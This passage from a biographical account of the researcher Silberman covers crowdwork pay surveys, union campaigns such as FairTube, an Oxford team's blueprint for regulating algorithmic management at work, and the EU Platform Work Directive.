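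### The Frankfurt Paper and the ILO survey

Silberman was the lead author and coordinator of the Frankfurt Paper on Platform-Based Work, as Silberman and Harmon (2017) note in *Rating Working Conditions in Digital Labor Platforms*. It came out of a meeting in Frankfurt in April 2016 between staff from nine unions and worker organisations. The organisations behind the paper included IG Metall, Unionen, the Austrian Chamber of Labour and two American unions. They called on platforms to obey existing law and classify workers correctly, and demanded pay of at least the minimum wage, social protection, a way to resolve disputes, and the right to organise and bargain collectively.

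Unions agreed less on how to achieve this. The Swedish unions wanted European law only to remove the obstacles to collective bargaining by self-employed workers, and to leave the details to the unions. They worried that workers would have less reason to join if the state did the unions' work. Harmon and Silberman saw the appeal of agreements that fit each platform, but doubted that every union had the power to win them. The largest platforms were American companies operating worldwide, while most unions could organise in only one country.

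Silberman turned the paper's principles into a more specific set of 15 criteria, including ones on pay, evaluation, dismissal and whether workers could take their work history to another platform.

Better evidence on pay came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Silberman and Harmon wrote its report, *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018), with three others. The ILO surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries in 2015 and 2017. Researchers at IG Metall added interviews and further surveys, including one of 256 workers.

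The workers used AMT, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. Gizmodo reported that they earned an average of $4.43 per paid hour, or $3.31 once the ILO counted unpaid work such as searching for tasks and checking clients. A 2019 VoxEU column by the team that wrote the report put the unpaid time at about 20 minutes an hour. If those minutes came on top of each paid hour, they explain the gap almost exactly, because $4.43 over 80 minutes is about $3.32 an hour. Average earnings ranged from $2 to $6.50 an hour in 2017. Of the workers, 88% wanted more crowdwork, on average another 12 hours a week.

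The microwork market has changed a great deal since the survey, and AMT has closed. The survey showed that low pay and unpaid time spent searching for tasks were not limited to AMT, the focus of most earlier research. The report proposed 18 criteria for fairer microwork, but platforms did not have to follow them. Binding European rules came only in 2024, with the Platform Work Directive.

### Data protection and FairTube

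In a 2020 working paper for the European Trade Union Institute, Silberman and the labour researcher Hannah Johnston examined whether a code under Article 40 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, could help workers and responsible platforms. Article 40 lets industry associations write detailed rules for how their members handle personal data and submit them to a data protection authority for approval. Because ratings and work histories are personal data, such a code could cover much of how platforms manage people. It would have more official standing than the crowdsourcing code, but joining would still be voluntary, and it could not set pay.

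YouTube was harder to influence than the German platforms because it had signed nothing and did not regard its creators as its workers. In 2019 IG Metall and the YouTubers Union, a group of video creators, started a joint campaign called FairTube. They wanted YouTube to publish its criteria for deciding which videos could earn advertising money and to explain individual decisions. They also asked for a human contact, an independent body for disputes and a say in important changes. Talks planned for that autumn did not take place because Google, YouTube's owner, would not meet the YouTubers Union. The campaign later became a nonprofit association, FairTube e.V., and Silberman was a founding member.

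Johnston and Silberman wrote about crowdwork again, with other researchers, in a 2025 article that the University of Oxford lists among Silberman's publications. Its title refers to improving working conditions for crowdworkers and to "institutional experiments" for work that crosses jurisdictions. The Ombuds Office was one such experiment. Workers in any country could use it, but only against companies that had chosen to join, whereas a national law binds every company but usually applies only within that country.

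## What has the research at Oxford proposed, and what does Silberman do now?

After IG Metall, Silberman worked as a programmer at Organise, which gives people tools and contacts for winning changes at work. The job lasted from October 2020 to May 2022, according to Silberman's personal website. Silberman then joined iManage at Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, and moved from urging platforms to sign voluntary codes to working on laws they would have to obey.

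Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law, leads iManage, and the European Research Council funds it. The team studies how employment law can respond when automation replaces bosses rather than workers (CORDIS, *Rethinking Employment Law for a world of Algorithmic Management*). Silberman's colleagues on the project were Halefom Abraha (data protection), Aislinn Kelly-Lyth (algorithmic discrimination) and Sangh Rakshita (technology regulation). All three have since left. Abraha teaches at Utrecht, Kelly-Lyth is a barrister and Rakshita is doing a doctorate at Tilburg.

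### The blueprint

The team's main proposal is a blueprint for a law on algorithmic management, which Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2023) published as *Regulating algorithmic management* in the European Labour Law Journal. They found gaps in how existing law handles two problems. The first is that software collects so much data about workers that it harms their privacy and leaves employers knowing far more than workers do. The second is the loss of human agency as software takes over decisions that managers used to make.

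The blueprint has eight policy options. Four limit what employers may do with data or make them disclose it. The other four involve people at different points around the "loop", the process in which software turns data about a worker into a decision. The usual demand is for a "human in the loop", someone who takes part in the decision. The team also wanted workers' representatives to have a say before an employer introduces the software, workers to be able to challenge its decisions afterwards, and employers to assess its effects from "above".

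Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief from June 2026, sets out eight options along the same lines and adds examples from newer laws. It draws on the team's work and lists Silberman among the researchers, but Adams-Prassl issued it, so its exact wording is not necessarily Silberman's. This is what it proposes:

| Option | What the 2026 brief would require |
|---|---|
| 1. Bans | No monitoring off duty, in private spaces or of conversations with worker representatives. No emotional manipulation, and no predicting who will exercise legal rights such as joining a union |
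| 2. Limited purposes | Software only where the employment contract strictly requires it, where the law demands it or where it protects someone's vital interests, and only if its use is proportionate |
| 3. Information for workers | Notice when they apply, when they get an offer and at least once a year, covering the data, the weightings and the consequences |
| 4. Information for representatives | The same facts about the system, individual workers' data if those workers consent, and a right to bring collective claims |
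| 5. In the loop | No automated dismissals, and meaningful human involvement in every dismissal |
| 6. After the loop | A written explanation, a discussion with someone who has authority, a human review and correction of errors |
| 7. Before the loop | Consultation with representatives on developing, buying, configuring and changing the software |
| 8. Above the loop | A yearly assessment of the effects on working conditions, public except for confidential details |

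Under the second option, employers could no longer rely on workers' consent, which workers are rarely free to refuse, or on "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that lets an organisation process data for its own reasonable purposes. This might outlaw one of the brief's examples of good algorithmic management. BT Group, the telecoms company, took input from workers when it built a program to assign their repair jobs. The program saved money, and the workers kept some control over their schedules. But it is hard to argue that BT's employment contracts strictly required it. A law this restrictive would probably need an exception for tools that workers have agreed to collectively.

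The brief presents several rules as examples of California employment law, but they come from AB 1651, a bill the state legislature never passed.

### A worker whom software selects for dismissal

Suppose a warehouse uses software to rank its packers by speed, and the software lists one of them for dismissal. If the brief's proposals were law, the employer would have had to consult the packers' representatives before buying the software. The packer would have known since applying for the job that the software would rank them, what it measured, and that a low score could lead to dismissal. The employer could not have used data from the packer's breaks or time off.

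Under the brief's proposal, the software could not dismiss anyone. A manager would have to be meaningfully involved, and signing the list would probably not be enough. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the people who receive it rely heavily on it. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions, including for decisions that a contract requires. The brief would remove those exceptions for dismissals.

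The packer could then ask for a written explanation. Suppose the explanation lists 40 minutes of idle time a day, and the packer answers that a scanner kept breaking down. The packer could discuss this with someone who has the authority to change the decision, ask for a human review, and have the dismissal corrected if the facts were wrong. With the packer's consent, the packer's representatives could ask for the data and check whether the same scanner had led to other dismissals. They could also bring a case for the whole group.

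These rights would be most useful when the software had made a mistake. The brief sets no deadline for the review, which matters to someone who has stopped being paid. If the figures are right but the speed target is too high, a right to accurate decisions does not help much, because the packer would need some way to change the target.

Adams-Prassl had doubts about relying on the manager even before issuing the brief. In *The algorithmic boss*, an earlier University of Oxford article about the research, Adams-Prassl called a human in the loop a possible start that often won't work, because it doesn't necessarily prevent bias or error. The rights before and after the decision therefore matter more.

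### Is consultation enough?

Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach argued for giving workers more power over the software. Their article, *Collective regulation of algorithmic management* (2023), called for extensive rights of co-determination because of the power that algorithmic management gives employers. Under these rights, an employer needs the agreement of worker representatives for certain decisions. Works councils in Germany already have such rights on some matters. Adams and Wenckebach also proposed ways to improve the blueprint, which appeared in the same special issue. Silberman and the rest of the team edited that issue.

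The team treats information and consultation as a minimum. Adams-Prassl would add algorithmic management to the EU's 2002 directive on consulting workers. Where a country already gives workers stronger rights, such as co-determination, the law would extend those rights to algorithmic management.

In a country with only consultation, the packers' representatives could object to the speed target but the employer could keep it anyway, whereas co-determination over the target would let them refuse to agree to it. Adams and Wenckebach have the stronger argument about power, and Silberman's dissertation had also called for formal powers that managers could not easily get around. The team's version would be easier to pass, because it adds an item to an existing law and does not ask countries without co-determination to create it. Both approaches depend on workers having representatives, and many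 workplaces have none. Adams and Wenckebach also discussed the limits of imposing co-determination by law.

### The Platform Work Directive

While the team was working on the blueprint, the EU was negotiating a narrower law, the Platform Work Directive, which the European Commission had proposed at the end of 2021. Most of the debate was about whether platforms were wrongly treating employees as self-employed, but the draft also had rules on algorithmic management.

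Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023) examined those rules in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*, first released as a preprint in October 2022. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns both study the regulation of algorithms. The three thought the rules were generally well drafted, but they expected platforms to lobby against them and looked for wording that a platform could misread or exploit. They wanted better explanations of the software before and after it made decisions, a stronger standard for people reviewing those decisions, and realistic plans for letting workers communicate. They also wanted a way to monitor the effects on workers without collecting too much data about them.

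The EU adopted the directive in October 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The result for human review is mixed. A person must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. The platform has two weeks to reply to a worker's request for review, while the Commission's draft gave larger platforms one week. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights. The directive sets out these steps but gives reviewers little guidance on a decision that was harsh yet broke no rule.

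The directive also requires platforms to give workers channels for contacting one another and their representatives without surveillance. Workers on AMT had needed outside forums for this. In a 2025 blog post that Adams-Prassl summarises, Maria Ebenhöh and colleagues pointed out that practical questions remained, including who would moderate the discussions, how to keep them secure and how to handle different languages. National governments and the platforms therefore had to come up with realistic plans.

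The final law comes closer to what Veale, Silberman and Binns wanted on monitoring. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating, at least every two years, how their automated systems affect workers. They may not process personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, or to infer whether they belong to a union.

The directive does not protect the warehouse packer, because it covers only people who work through digital labour platforms. In *Digital Labor Platforms as Machines of Production*, Veena Dubal and Vitor Araújo Filgueiras made a broader version of this criticism. They argued that platforms are machines for managing labour rather than a distinct kind of firm, so a law that covers only platforms leaves out far too much.

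The iManage team agreed that the EU needed a wider law. Kelly-Lyth, Silberman, Abraha and Adams-Prassl called for one in WIRED in January 2023, almost two years before the EU adopted the directive. In November 2025 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) published a study of policy options for algorithmic management, to help the Parliament's employment committee prepare a request for legislation. That December, the Parliament asked the Commission to introduce a law, which normally only the Commission can do. In June 2026 the team's brief still listed the lack of protection for workers outside platforms as a gap.

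Silberman, Amélie Sutterer-Kipping, Athanasios Tragiannis and Adams-Prassl also wrote the chapter on algorithmic management in an article-by-article legal commentary on the directive, published in 2026.

### How much did the team influence the directive?

According to *The algorithmic boss*, the directive adopted several aspects of the blueprint and gave new rights to 43 million gig workers. The researchers assisted legislators during the negotiations, according to *Regulating algorithmic management to ensure a fairer future for workers*, a University of Oxford notice about the team's 2025 university award. They also helped the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, draft a bill on AI at work.

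After a conference in 2022, the team discussed a draft of the blueprint with members of the European Parliament and Commission representatives, according to CORDIS. But the Commission had published its own proposal in December 2021, which already included a chapter on algorithmic management. The blueprint could therefore have influenced only later changes, and these accounts contain no example of a change that the team brought about. Both the blueprint and the final law include a ban on automated dismissals, but this overlap alone does not show that the blueprint influenced the law.

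Silberman's profile on Newspeak House's *Faculty* page makes the smaller claim that Turkopticon and the work at IG Metall were part of a large, international effort in research, software, organising and policy that contributed to the directive. This is easier to believe, and would also fairly describe the Oxford research. Silberman advised EU institutions for IG Metall before the Commission made its proposal, and many other people in unions, universities and governments advised them too.

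### Why do computing systems violate human rights?

Silberman describes the current research as an attempt to find out why human rights violations are so common in computing and how to stop them. *Information systems practice for the age of consequences*, a 2023 sequel to the paper on computing and the environment, suggests part of an answer. In it, Silberman took the view that institutions hold back progress on environmental problems more than technology does, and that developing technology can be "politics by other means".

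The same reasoning applies to the packer. If the software dismisses people unfairly, the cause usually includes decisions people made about buying it, what it would measure and how workers could object. Fixing a bug in the code would leave those decisions in place.

Silberman wrote the 2023 paper mainly for students who planned to work in technology outside universities, a more practical audience than the researchers Silberman had advised in 2015. The paper offers six pieces of advice and draws on organisational psychology and software engineering, because people who build systems also have to deal with the organisations that own them.

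Silberman explored another possible remedy in *Mitigating algorithmic harms*, a talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in October 2023. According to the abstract, Silberman looked at how societies govern other technologies and engineering fields, and considered whether making software engineering and administration more professional could reduce the harm from automated decisions. The talk focused on harms that researchers and journalists had already documented, especially at work and in government, rather than dangers from more powerful future AI.

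Professionalisation can mean anything from better training to a licence that an engineer can lose for misconduct. The abstract does not propose licensing, and it describes the research as "very preliminary". A licence could give an engineer a reason to refuse to build a system that dismisses people illegally, and some protection when an employer insists. But this would work only if a professional body or a court backed the engineer. On Silberman's account of institutions, an employer would probably put its business plan ahead of a code of ethics that lacked this support.

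Silberman also returned to researching online work in these years. The University of Oxford lists a 2023 paper by Silberman and others that treats content marketplaces as digital labour platforms and argues for decent work for content creators. FairTube had made similar demands of YouTube. Silberman contributed to a 2024 study by Kingsley and others, which found that poor information in online job advertisements made it harder for people on low incomes to use job platforms.

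### Present roles

As of late 2026, Silberman is still a postdoctoral researcher on iManage. On 25 June 2026, the project held a conference in Oxford on workers' right to shape AI. Adams-Prassl presented its proposals, and Silberman chaired two panels on the institutions that could give workers more say (University of Oxford, *Reimagining the Future of Work*, 2026). Irani spoke on another panel.

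Silberman teaches a module at Newspeak House on how technical systems shape, and are shaped by, things like laws, business models and office culture. The module has no fixed curriculum, and the college's fellows bring their own projects. Every session is optional, according to Silberman's guide to the module, *Sociotechnical Systems*. The suggested reading includes Elinor Ostrom, whose work was central to Silberman's dissertation, and an essay arguing that maintenance often matters more than innovation.

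Silberman is also a consultant to the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), a worldwide federation of unions. The work covers research, policy and training on AI in the workplace, and support in ILO negotiations on decent work in the platform economy, which led to Convention No. 193 in June 2026. Governments, employers and workers' organisations negotiate ILO conventions together, so no one side's advisers wrote the text alone. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it.
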